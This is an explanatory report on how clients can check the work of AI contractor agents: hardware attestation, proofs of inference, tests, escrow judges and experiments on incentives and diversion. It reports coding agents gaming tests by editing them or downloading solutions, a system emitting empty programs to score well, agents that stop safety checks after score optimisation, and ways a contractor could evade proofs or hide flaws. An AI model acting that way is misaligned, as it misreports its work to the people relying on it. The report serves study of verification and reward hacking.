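Attestation assures the parties to a proof-carrying contract that the host is running the published Airlock software and not an altered copy. In a typical design, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. A party then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, a genuine processor has loaded that software. An AI provider can use the same method to show which model it is running, if the attestation also covers the model's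 weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies.

A client who relies on attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as its timing or power use. Attestation also requires particular processors, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. However, it does not require a mathematical proof of every calculation, so it can cover a large model without the enormous extra computation that such proofs need.

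A signed report establishes which software is running, but the client usually cares about how well it works. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems through which agents hire and pay each other, similarly distinguishes a contractor's identity, which a registry can confirm, from its ability to do the job. A provider can link the two by attaching test results to the attested software, so the client knows it is dealing with the system that earned the scores. A good average on past tasks still doesn't show that the contractor took care with the current one.

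### Proofs of inference

Inference is the computation by which a trained model turns a prompt into a reply. With a proof of inference, the client no longer needs to trust the chip's manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. After each reply, it gives a proof that those weights produce exactly that text from the prompt and a random seed that the provider did not choose. Anyone can check the proof without holding the weights or repeating the computation.

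A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the model's weights secret. Solberg's system is not yet zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights.

Such a proof requires exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI hardware rounds its results, and the rounding can change with the order of the additions. This can change a token, and with it all the text that follows. Solberg therefore replaces the model's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, the whole-number version's top-ranked token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models score 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals on two standard tests. A client that requires such a proof may therefore get a slightly worse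 model.

In 2026, researchers reported proofs for models ranging from very small to very large. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures proving times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time for zkLLM, an earlier proof system. The table lists these results with those for Sable and FlashProve. The times can't be used to rank the systems because the hardware and the amount of text differ.

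| Source of the figure | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion weights | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 CPU threads |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion weights, using zkLLM | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
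| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, on one GPU |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, on one GPU |

The proofs take much longer than the work they certify. Solberg takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute the same tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

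Suppose that the contractor uses 2 million tokens to write the sales-data program, in requests of 4,096 tokens to a model like Solberg's. Proving all 488 requests would cost about $31 and occupy one GPU for twelve and a half hours. That may be acceptable for a valuable program. But if the contractor has to pay for the proofs from a fixed computing budget, a budget that would buy 2 million tokens without proofs buys only about 39,000 to 48,000 with them. Enforcing the choice of model would then make additional care far more expensive. This would be diversion, even if using the right model and taking care did not otherwise compete. The client can prevent it by paying for the proofs separately.

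Some systems save money by proving less. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, but the provider can choose to check every token against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve would also accept a reply the provider had cut short, whereas Sable proves that the reply ended where it should.

In Song's scheme, the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then proves only randomly chosen parts of it. If a share d of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss the problem with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. When half is wrong, ten checks miss it about one time in a thousand. A dishonest provider could keep trying until it got lucky, so Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups, enough to protect against an enormous number of attempts. With these settings, the guarantee covers only providers that cheat on at least half of the computation or half of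 the tokens. Lowering that threshold to a tenth requires 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves a sample of a model's layers, and reports one run on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that is much faster still. The provider commits to the record of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only selected parts for the client to check.

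Even a proof of every token does not establish that the answer is good. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not protect against a model that shortens its own reasoning, or against false information from outside tools. In the sales-data contract, the contractor writes its own prompts, so it could ask the agreed model for the quickest program that passes the tests and truthfully prove that the model replied to that request. It could also have a cheaper model write the program and then ask the agreed model to copy it out. The client could discover either trick by reading the prompts, but not from a proof that keeps them secret.

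### Tests as samples of behaviour

A test runs the delivered program on a chosen input and compares its answer with the expected one. A pass establishes that the program gave the expected answer on that input under the test conditions. The client must still assume that the expected answer is right and that the contractor could not interfere with the test.

How much a pass reveals about other inputs depends on how the client chose the tests. Suppose one sale in a thousand has no date and the program loses all such sales. If the client tests 100 sales drawn at random, there is a 90% chance that all of them have dates and the program passes. The client would need about 3,000 random sales to have a 95% chance of including at least one undated sale. If it tests only sales it typed in by hand, it may never include an undated one.

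These calculations also hold only if the contractor didn't write its program to recognise the tests. If it did, thousands of passes are very little evidence about the remaining records. A contractor with a limited budget might also stop working once the tests pass, which is less dishonest.

A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has thought of. Suppose the contract requires that every sale in the shops' files appear exactly once in the final table, with its original amount. If the contractor proves that its program does this, the program can't lose undated sales, even though nobody mentioned dates. But it could date them all 1 January 1970 and still satisfy the clause. If a shop accidentally sends the same sale twice, the clause requires the program to count it twice. Because the proof covers every possible file, the remaining errors come from what the clause leaves out or gets wrong.

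### Approvals and signed claims

When neither a formal clause nor a set of tests describes good work well enough, the parties can appoint someone to judge the work. An escrow program can confirm that the right judge approved the work, but not that the work deserved approval. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents. None fully established that accepted work met the agreed requirements. Seven established this in part or under extra assumptions, and five did not establish it at all. Some of those five only handle payments and were never meant to check the work.

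A contractor can also do good work and fail to get it accepted. None of the 12 systems fully guaranteed that honest contractors could get satisfactory work accepted within reasonable limits of time and cost. A judge might refuse to respond, for example, or the escrow program might ignore valid evidence. Appointing several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because judges that share a model or a source of information may make the same mistakes.

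Evidence on how unreliable such judges can be is limited. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) reports a pilot in which groups of AI reviewers examined solutions to 100 programming problems. The same group's false-positive rate differed by about 40 percentage points between two collections of problems. Kadaboina suspects that the quality of the reference solutions explains much of the difference, but cannot rule out that the reviewers' prompts suited one collection better. Either way, a client should be cautious about assuming that a reviewer that did well on one kind of code will do as well on another.

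Kadaboina's main proposal is that agents attach a record to each important claim, giving its source and how to check it. An auditor could then confirm, for instance, that a medical agent had copied a laboratory result correctly, but whether the diagnosis was right would remain a matter of judgment. The auditor would also have to trust the source, since an agent could invent a document and cite it accurately.

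Such records could make part of the contractor's handover note verifiable. If the note states that the program processed a million sales in 40 seconds, the client can check that claim against the recorded measurement. But if the contractor leaves a flaw out of the note, the client has no claim to check. Verifying the claims in these notes might make contractors less candid, because they could avoid trouble by claiming less.

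### Coverage of the sales-data contract

Checks can draw an agent's effort away from a term only if they leave part of it uncovered and that part needs the same time or tokens as the covered terms. Care over untested cases and ease of maintenance can both lose effort this way, unless work on the tests also makes them easier to achieve.

Candour is different because disclosing a known flaw takes only a sentence. Looking for flaws takes effort, but that belongs under care. A contractor that hides a flaw is usually protecting its fee or reputation rather than saving effort. Stronger enforcement could still encourage it to hide flaws, for instance if admitting one would put the escrow payment at risk. Favouring its own database is also mainly a matter of self-interest, although a fair comparison with other databases would take some time.

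| Term | Check that could cover it | What remains | Does the uncovered part compete for effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A clause that the Airlock enforces | Very little, if the clock is right | Covered |
| Spending cap | A clause on recorded commitments | Charges that break the payment service's own limits | Covered |
| Tests passed | The escrow program runs the tests | Behaviour on all other inputs, which falls under care | Covered |
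| Identity of the model | Attestation or a proof of inference | Lazy prompts, short reasoning and copied work, which fall under care | Covered, but proofs can make care more expensive |
| Ease of later maintenance | Automatic limits on length and complexity, or a rating by an agreed AI model | Code that meets the limits or impresses the model but is hard to change | Yes, unless tidy code also helps with the tests |
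| Care over cases the tests miss | A proof that the program never loses or alters a sale | Invented dates, double counting and anything else the clause overlooks | Yes, unless studying odd records also helps with the tests |
| Candour about known weaknesses | Records that let the client check each stated claim | Flaws that the contractor leaves out | Hardly: disclosure takes little effort |
| Not favouring its own products | A clause that bans named products or caps their price | A self-serving choice among the permitted products | Only the time needed to compare alternatives |

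## Whether AI agents behave as the model assumes

In the Holmström-Milgrom model, enforcing one term draws effort away from another only if the agent has limited effort, responds to rewards, and was willingly doing some of the unrewarded work. These assumptions are reasonable for factory workers but less obvious for a language model, which doesn't get tired and has no use for wages, so each needs separate evidence.

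### Effort measured in tokens

An AI agent's effort still costs money, because whoever runs the agent pays for its tokens. Sreenivas and Larson treat this bill as the cost of effort for their contractor, which secretly chooses its language model and how many tokens to use. The client pays it a share of the value of its answers. With x tokens, the contractor's accuracy is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the language model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. Models also use up a fixed number of tokens before they can answer anything. The contractor adds tokens until the last one costs as much as it earns.

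Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open models. On a set of mathematics problems, the version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights could reach 50% accuracy, and the version with 3 billion could reach 82%. With the larger model priced at four times as much per token, the contractor should run the smaller model until the contractor's share of the value reaches 0.367, and the larger model above that. A simple learning algorithm, which tried different choices and tracked what they earned, switched to the larger model at 0.409.

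The same curves can be used to predict the effect of attestation. With a share of 0.3, the contractor runs the smaller model for about 660 tokens per question and gets 47% right. If attestation forces it to run the larger model, it cuts back to about 550 tokens because each token costs four times as much, but it gets 68% right. The client is better off even though the contractor reduces the number of tokens, which nobody can check.

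The learning algorithm responds to incentives because Sreenivas and Larson built it to maximize its earnings, so its behaviour does not show what a language model would do. When they prompted a much stronger language model to make the choice instead, it mostly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. Their contract also covers only one kind of quality, so the contractor has no second term to neglect.

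Because tokens cost money, tasks can compete for them, but only when the budget is tight. Accuracy levels off as a contractor uses more tokens, so one with plenty gains little by spending more of them on the tests, and could spend the rest on unusual records without doing worse on the tests. The spending cap in the sales-data contract makes it more likely that the tests and the unusual records compete for tokens.

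### A fixed budget divided among many qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. In their model, the work has N qualities and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, and each quality improves with effort at a diminishing rate. The client gives quality i an importance of wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at a rate of rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

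λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the client's real aims.

The proof compares the agent's weight on each quality with the client's weight, wᵢ. The ratio of the agent's weight to the client's is 1 − λ for every unevaluated quality and larger for every evaluated one. If the agent gave some unevaluated quality as much effort as the client would like, it would also give every other quality at least as much as the client would like, and the evaluated ones more, which would exceed the budget. So each unevaluated quality gets less effort than the client would like. Wang and Huang's lemma covers this strict shortfall only for qualities that respond to effort in the same way, but the argument holds without that condition as long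 as every quality gets some effort.

For example, suppose a job has two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The client wants a 50-50 split. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, at a rate of 1, and λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, and it splits its effort 80-20. Doubling the rate makes the split 90-10.

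The model assumes a great deal of goodwill from the agent. If the evaluation rewards nothing, the agent's weights are in the same proportions as the client's, and it spends its whole budget as the client would like. In the model, the agent therefore neglects work only when rewards divert its budget to other work. The model doesn't cover an agent that skips unrewarded work whether or not there is an evaluation.

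Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they ran no experiments, so their proof does not show how large the shortfall is in practice. They accept that work on one quality may improve another, but argue that this only reduces the shortfall. They may be right, but an agent can fall short of the ideal even when enforcement has helped. In the earlier example with complements, a rate of 1 for the tests raised care from 2 to 2.67, which was still only half the ideal of 5.33.

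Their index for predicting which qualities an agent will neglect is less reliable. It divides the agent's weight on a quality by the client's. They claim that, if all qualities respond to effort alike, an evaluated quality gets too much effort when the index is above 1 and too little when it is below. This doesn't follow when the effort budget is fixed. If the reward from the evaluation in their example is 0.9, the index for the first quality is 0.95, which predicts too little effort, but the agent gives that quality 78 units instead of the ideal 50.

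Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents with many tools. Each of T tools adds at least one quality, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If a fraction α of the pairs interact, then

N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2.

The number of qualities thus grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the covered proportion K/N tends to zero. Suppose every pair interacts and the client can afford three checks per tool. The client then covers 30 of 55 qualities (55%) with 10 tools, but 300 of 5,050 (6%) with 100 tools.

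Wang and Huang's conclusion that neglect grows without limit relies on a count of qualities, which doesn't reflect how much each one matters. A payment agent's tools may interact in thousands of trivial ways and one important way, which determines whether the money reaches the right account. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with counting software tests, since one hard test can cover the same function as a hundred trivial ones.

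Even if all qualities matter equally, lower coverage need not mean a larger loss. With square roots, λ = 0.5 and a reward rate of 1 for each covered quality, the loss falls from 4.8% of the ideal value with 10 tools to 2.4% with 100, because fewer qualities carry a reward that could distract the agent. If the total reward instead grows with the value of the whole job, each covered quality carries a larger reward as coverage falls. The loss then rises from 9% to 55%, because a large reward is concentrated on a small part of the job.

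### Promises of money

Telling a language model that it will earn money doesn't seem to make it do better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Prompts that offered money for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, 240 runs in all, and also found no detectable effect from the wording of incentives.

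Su argues that such promises are not real incentives, because they lead to no payment and don't change what the agent can do. In the same experiment, a policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This is evidence that extra resources help, not that the models worked harder to earn them. Su also reports simulations in which incentives improve an agent's work, but Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives.

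These results don't rule out diversion, which requires only that rewards affect how an agent divides its effort. A model that is counting zeros has no other task to spend effort on, so it may already be doing as well as it can.

### A costly favour to another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether agents respond to rewards when they have to choose between two kinds of work. In the game, two agents each pick an option from their own list. They can see a score for every option, but one option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Before picking, each agent either answers a question for a local reward of 0.35 or pays to query the other agent's list. An agent that queries can then post a warning on a shared board. The team succeeds only if both agents pick the best safe option.

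To isolate the effect of incentives, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the agent queried and failed if it answered its own question. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share of that. Querying therefore changed the agent's own payoff by

its share − 0.35 − the cost of the query.

For example, if a query costs 0.1, the agent gains by querying only when its share is above 0.45. Below that share, querying still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off.

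Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. For three models, the table compares the share at which they switched to querying with the predicted share, and gives their query rates near that point.

| Model | Average error in the switching point | Queries when it loses 0.05 | Queries when it breaks even | Queries when it gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
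| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

These three models evidently respond to rewards. The other two, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, queried more than half the time throughout, so they had no switching point. Muse did query more often when its share was larger.

The experiment also gives some evidence of willing effort. Across all cases where a query lowered the agent's own payoff, Fable 5 queried 97.9% of the time and Opus 46.3%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misunderstood the rules. In some explanations, they acknowledged the loss and said they accepted it for the other agent's safety.

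Opus queried only 14.8% of the time when it stood to lose 0.05 but 46.3% of the time overall, so it must have queried much more often when it stood to lose more. This is strange, and Opus's small average error doesn't show it, because the error measures only where the model switched.

Fable 5 was much less willing to query in the full game, where its partner could also choose. The team scored 0.35 if both agents answered their own questions, or 0.65 minus the query cost if both queried and used the warnings correctly, so querying was better for the team at any cost below 0.30. Fable's query rate was 55.6% when queries were free, but only 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. Sol's rate was still 98.9% at 0.15, and fell to 4.4% at 0.40. A model's willingness to cooperate in one version of a task is therefore a poor guide to its willingness in another.

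Malenfant's experiment varied the query cost and the agent's share but kept the local reward at 0.35, so it doesn't test diversion directly. According to the formula, raising the local reward by 0.1 should discourage queries exactly as much as raising the query cost by 0.1. If the models respond to both changes the same way, a higher local reward would cause diversion in Sol and Nemotron but have little effect on Fable.

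### Agents that trade with each other

Agents that represent different companies seem to do much less for each other. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a seller and a buyer. The seller can pay $8,000 to adapt a machine to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but makes it no more useful to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller adapted the machine, but no court can verify it. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because a seller that has spent the money can't stop the buyer from offering a very low price.

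Yao and colleagues compared the agents with people who had played the same game in a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. The table gives the percentage of all pairs in which the seller adapted the machine.

| Terms | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract: the buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| The sale takes place at $15,000 whatever the seller does | 23.4% | 0%, because no buyer signed |
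| The buyer may buy at $15,000 or name its own price | 67.2% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000; otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |

The last contract works because the buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted machine but not for an ordinary one. If the buyer can also set the price, it can offer $1,000, and a seller that has already spent $8,000 is better off accepting. The AI agents foresaw this and didn't adapt the machine, but most people adapted it anyway.

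The agents' choices hardly changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit or explained the rules without payoff formulas. Across all the variants in which the buyer named the price, only 2 of 5,194 sellers without protection against a low offer adapted the machine. When the researchers changed the option price so that adapting lost money, 184 of 185 agents declined to adapt, so they were not simply repeating a textbook answer that options protect sellers.

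A further variant let the seller name the price. Without a contract, the seller adapted the machine in all 192 games and then charged close to its full value. When the buyer had the right to buy at $15,000, the seller adapted it in none of 192. Under that contract, adapting would have earned the seller $7,000 after costs, while an ordinary machine sold for up to $10,000. The enforceable price clause eliminated work that no court could verify. This resembles the cases in which a formal contract removes the reason to do something it can't require, but it isn't diversion in the strict sense, because the seller didn't move effort to another task and hadn't promised to adapt the machine.

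Opus 4.8 helped another agent at a loss to itself in Malenfant's game, while Opus 5.5 refused to in this one. The results may differ because the models are different versions, or because Opus 4.8 was helping a teammate in danger while Opus 5.5 was dealing with a customer who wanted a better machine. Another possible reason is that Yao and colleagues' agents acted as a company's sales or purchasing staff, even when nobody told them to maximize profit. A contractor's agent is in much the same position, so their result is probably the better guide to the sales-data contract, although their agents met only once and had no reputation to protect.

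Opus buyers also showed slight signs of reciprocity. Yao and colleagues told some of them, partway through a game, that the seller had adapted the machine. Without a contract, 11 of 64 offered at least enough to cover the seller's cost. When the buyer had the right to buy at $15,000, only 3 of 64 made such an offer.

### Optimising an agent for its score

In the games so far, the agents read about their rewards in the prompt. Developers also use scores to train agents, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This training can produce diversion even in an agent that ignores promised rewards.

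Malenfant applied GEPA, a method in which a model reviews records of its own attempts and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Malenfant had designed the games so that the option with the highest visible score was always unsafe, and Muse's rewritten instructions were to avoid that option and pick the next best. Agents that know this rule can also collect the local reward and score 1.00. If both agents query, they can score at most 0.55 at the usual query cost of 0.10.

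Malenfant then kept Muse's new instructions but changed the games. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option was no longer related to the visible scores, and to zero when the unsafe option always had the lowest visible score. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of the first kind of game and 100% of the second.

Muse's choices in the original games were correct, so it didn't cheat there. But it lost the habit of checking, and so couldn't cope when circumstances changed. If both parties understood that the agent would check, this is diversion, because optimising for the score made the same model check less. However, Malenfant built the pattern into the games on purpose, and each query also lowered the score. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence about ordinary jobs, where a shortcut may be harder to find or may not exist.

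Diversion was not inevitable even in this game. Malenfant optimised Opus three times, and each version achieved 100% team success. One version queried every time and still achieved 100% when the games changed. The other two almost never queried, and their success fell to 12.5% and then zero, as Muse's did. A client could not have identified the reliable version from the original scores alone.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, rewards queries that improve the result. It creates several versions of each game that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible scores can succeed in all of them. It then replays each version with and without the query. The agent gets credit for querying only if it queries in every version and each query improves the final score by more than what the agent gives up to make it, including the lost local reward. The method first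 develops querying, passing on warnings and using them separately, then optimises all three together.

After CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every test game, including the changed ones. Smaller open models improved less. OLMo-7B reached only 42.2% team success in the original games, partly because it often failed to pass on or use what it had learned. After GEPA, its team success was 2.9%.

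CREDIT can also teach an agent to check when there is no need. Opus still queried every time in the changed games, but the share of queries that did better than the best option without one fell from 100% in the original games to 25% and then to zero. The method also requires the developer to know the hidden facts. For the sales-data contract, a developer would have to create sets of files that look alike but contain different hidden errors, and the agent could still neglect any kind of error the developer left out.

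### Coding agents trained on tests

The closest existing parallel to the sales-data contract is the training of coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the reward usually depends on passing tests. If rewarding test results causes diversion, training should make the code worse in ways the tests don't measure.

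Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, comes closest to the right experiment. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some for passing the original tests (about three per task) and others for passing a separate set (about 105 per task). Zhang then gave all the copies new tasks and used the larger kind of test set to measure how well their programs handled cases that the original tests would miss.

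The copies trained on the few tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower, and the data make a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Both groups also did better than the untrained model, so training on a few tests improved performance on cases those tests didn't cover. The original tests did reward some bad work, since nearly half of the programs that passed them but failed the additional tests were actually wrong. But such programs didn't become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so these errors were left over from before training. Zhang found much the same with two other small models, but all three had no more than about 1.5 billion weights and the tasks were short. Larger agents might learn to exploit weak tests over longer training.

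Training on tests can make an agent more careful. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a coding agent that earned a reward only if its program passed every hidden test. On one benchmark, training raised the share of attempts in which the agent wrote its own test or scratch file from 14.3% to 32.6%, and the share in which it ran tests after its last change from 83.9% to 91.9%. On another benchmark, where the untrained agent already wrote such files in most attempts, the increase in writing them was small. Checking and passing were complements here because the agent couldn't see the tests and had to look for mistakes itself to pass them. An agent that can see the tests has less reason to look for other mistakes.

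*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a less dramatic result. Training that rewarded only correct programs raised the share of problems the agent solved on its first attempt from 35.2% to 39.6%, while the precision of its own checks rose only from 26.8% to 28.5%. When training also rewarded good checks, the agent solved 43.0% of the problems and the precision of its checks rose to 41.7%. Neither kind of training improved correctness at the expense of checking, or checking at the expense of correctness.

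*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents in training sometimes gamed the tests by looking up the solution in a project's history, downloading it or editing the tests themselves. The developers then hid the history, blocked downloads and withheld the tests until grading. These agents faked the measured result, like the contractor that writes code to recognise the test files, but that doesn't show that they would otherwise have taken more care over anything the tests leave out.

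Programs that pass their tests often have other faults, but the reason is less clear. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review code that had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions and that many of the rejected ones had not fixed the underlying problem.

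METR didn't compare these agents with similar agents trained without tests, so its study can't separate diversion from residual defection. Unlike a human programmer, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. They dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer agents may do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified had become increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions during training.

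Tests that agents write themselves can be weak evidence too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that project maintainers accepted. Eighteen made a clear improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. The study didn't vary how strongly anyone enforced the tests, so the weak tests could reflect carelessness that existed regardless of enforcement.

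Some failures that look like neglect may instead come from the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing training tasks with unclear instructions, or with tests that didn't match the instructions, made test results a more reliable reward. On such tasks, an agent can follow the instructions carefully and still fail the tests, or pass them without doing what the client asked.

The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes the opposite trade-off, in which training for another quality reduced correctness. SafeCoder is a method for training models to write more secure code. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the security score of the model Phi-2 from 69.9 to 90.9 but lowered the proportion of programming problems solved from 48.3% to 46.1%. This is consistent with diversion on a small scale, although SafeCoder didn't reduce correctness in another model. The review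 also mentions a system that gamed its quality scores by producing empty programs or nothing but comments, which scored highly because they contain few faults to find.

Whether training on tests makes code harder to maintain remains largely untested. The review found no well-documented study that rewarded readability or maintainability in reinforcement learning and then measured those qualities independently. A researcher could extend Zhang's design by training copies of the same agent with weaker and stronger test rewards, then asking programmers to modify their code without knowing which copy wrote it.

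## Markets where either the service or the result is guaranteed

A driver whose car rattles can't tell whether it needs a new gearbox or a tightened bolt. Economists call such repairs credence goods because buyers have to trust the seller about what they need. Other examples are medical treatment, taxi rides in a strange city and software work. Laboratory markets for credence goods come close to a direct test of whether enforcement shifts defection to what can't be checked, because the experimenter can make one of the seller's duties verifiable and see how the seller handles the others.

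### Three ways to cheat and two rules

A dishonest mechanic can cheat a driver in three ways. Under-treatment means tightening a bolt when the gearbox is worn out, so the driver pays and still has a broken car. Over-treatment means replacing a sound gearbox. Overcharging means tightening a bolt, which was all the car needed, and billing for a new gearbox.

The contractor in the sales-data example could do the same. Suppose only the contractor can tell whether the shops' records are messy enough to need an expensive model instead of a cheap one. It under-treats if it uses the cheap model on messy records, over-treats if it uses the expensive model on tidy ones, and overcharges if it uses the cheap model on tidy records but bills for the expensive one.

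*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested two rules against these frauds. Under verifiability, the buyer can confirm which treatment the seller gave, so the seller must charge the price of that treatment. This ends overcharging, much as attestation would end false claims about which model did the work. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, which ends under-treatment, but may bill for either treatment. Both rules are perfectly enforced in the experiment because the software removes the forbidden option instead of punishing sellers who choose it.

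### What selfish sellers would do

The experiments all use the same parameters. The buyer gains 10 if the problem is solved and nothing otherwise. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves any problem. The cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only small problems, which are half of all problems. Sellers post a whole-number price for each treatment, and the buyer then picks a seller or stays out and receives 1.6. A buyer who enters must accept whatever the seller decides.

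Without a rule, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer then has a 50% chance of a cure, worth 5 on average, and so enters the market only if the higher price is at most 3.4. Competition pushes that price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves the seller a profit.

With verified treatment, the seller earns the low price minus 2 on the cheap treatment and the high price minus 6 on the expensive one. Buyers can work out which of these is larger:

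- If the cheap treatment earns more, the seller always gives it. The lowest profitable price is 3, which leaves the buyer 5 − 3 = 2.
- If the expensive treatment earns more, the seller always gives that. The lowest profitable price is 7, which leaves the buyer 10 − 7 = 3.
- If both earn the same, the seller has no reason to lie. Prices of 3 and 7 leave the buyer 10 − 5 = 5 on average.

Sellers who post 3 and 7 therefore attract all the buyers and treat them honestly. This assumes that a seller who gains nothing by cheating won't cheat.

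Under liability, the seller gives the right treatment, at an average cost of 4, and always charges the higher price. Competition brings that price down to 5.

| Rule | Predicted prices (cheap, expensive) | Predicted conduct | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any, 3 | Always the cheap treatment at the higher price | 2 | 1 |
| Verified treatment | 3, 7 | Honest | 5 | 1 |
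| Liability for the result | any, 5 | Right treatment, always at the higher price | 5 | 1 |

Verification should reduce under-treatment, though sellers can still under-treat. Without verification, a seller who under-treats saves 4 in costs and still charges the higher price, so it gains 4. With verification, it must charge the lower price, so it gains only 4 − g, where g is the gap between the two prices.

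Over-treating never pays without verification, because overcharging brings in the same money at a lower cost. Once verification rules out overcharging, over-treating pays whenever g is above 4. At prices of 3 and 9, for example, a seller facing a small problem could earn 7 by overcharging. With verification, the seller earns 1 by being honest and 3 by over-treating. The buyer pays 9 whether overcharged or over-treated, but over-treating also wastes 4 on unnecessary treatment.

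### How people behaved

In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, 936 students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In some markets the computer paired buyers and sellers at random, and in others the sellers competed for buyers. In some markets, buyers could also recognise sellers they had dealt with before.

| Market | Under-treatment: no rule | Under-treatment: verified | Over-treatment: no rule | Over-treatment: verified | Overcharging: no rule | Overcharging: liability |
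|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 53% | 60% | 6% | 5% | 88% | 75% |
| Random pairs, recognisable sellers | 56% | 38% | 6% | 12% | 62% | 70% |
| Competing sellers | 73% | 53% | 8% | 13% | 79% | 70% |
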